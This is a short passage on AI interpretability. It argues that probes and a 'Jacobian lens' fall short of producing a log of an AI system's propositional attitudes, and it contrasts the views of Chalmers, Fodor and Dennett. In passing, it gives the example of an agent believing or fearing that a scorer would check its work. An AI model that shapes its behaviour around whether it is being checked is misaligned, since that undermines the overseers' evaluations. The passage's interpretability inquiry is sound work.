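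A probe can do only a small part of this job. It measures one attitude towards a statement that somebody has already chosen, whereas making a log requires finding out which of endlessly many propositions the system has an attitude to. The Jacobian lens works without a pre-chosen statement, but it produces words, and a log must contain whole propositions and the attitude taken to each. If the lens produced the words "scorer" and "check", a reader would still have to find out whether the agent believed that the scorer would check its work, feared that it would, or had just ruled it out.

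Chalmers also wants the log to record, where possible, the inner mechanism responsible for each attitude. He treats this as an extension, so an entry could be correct even if nobody could identify the mechanism. A realist such as Fodor would consider a log without mechanisms unfinished, because he thinks the mechanism makes the entry true. Dennett would consider the log complete if people could use it to predict what the system did next.
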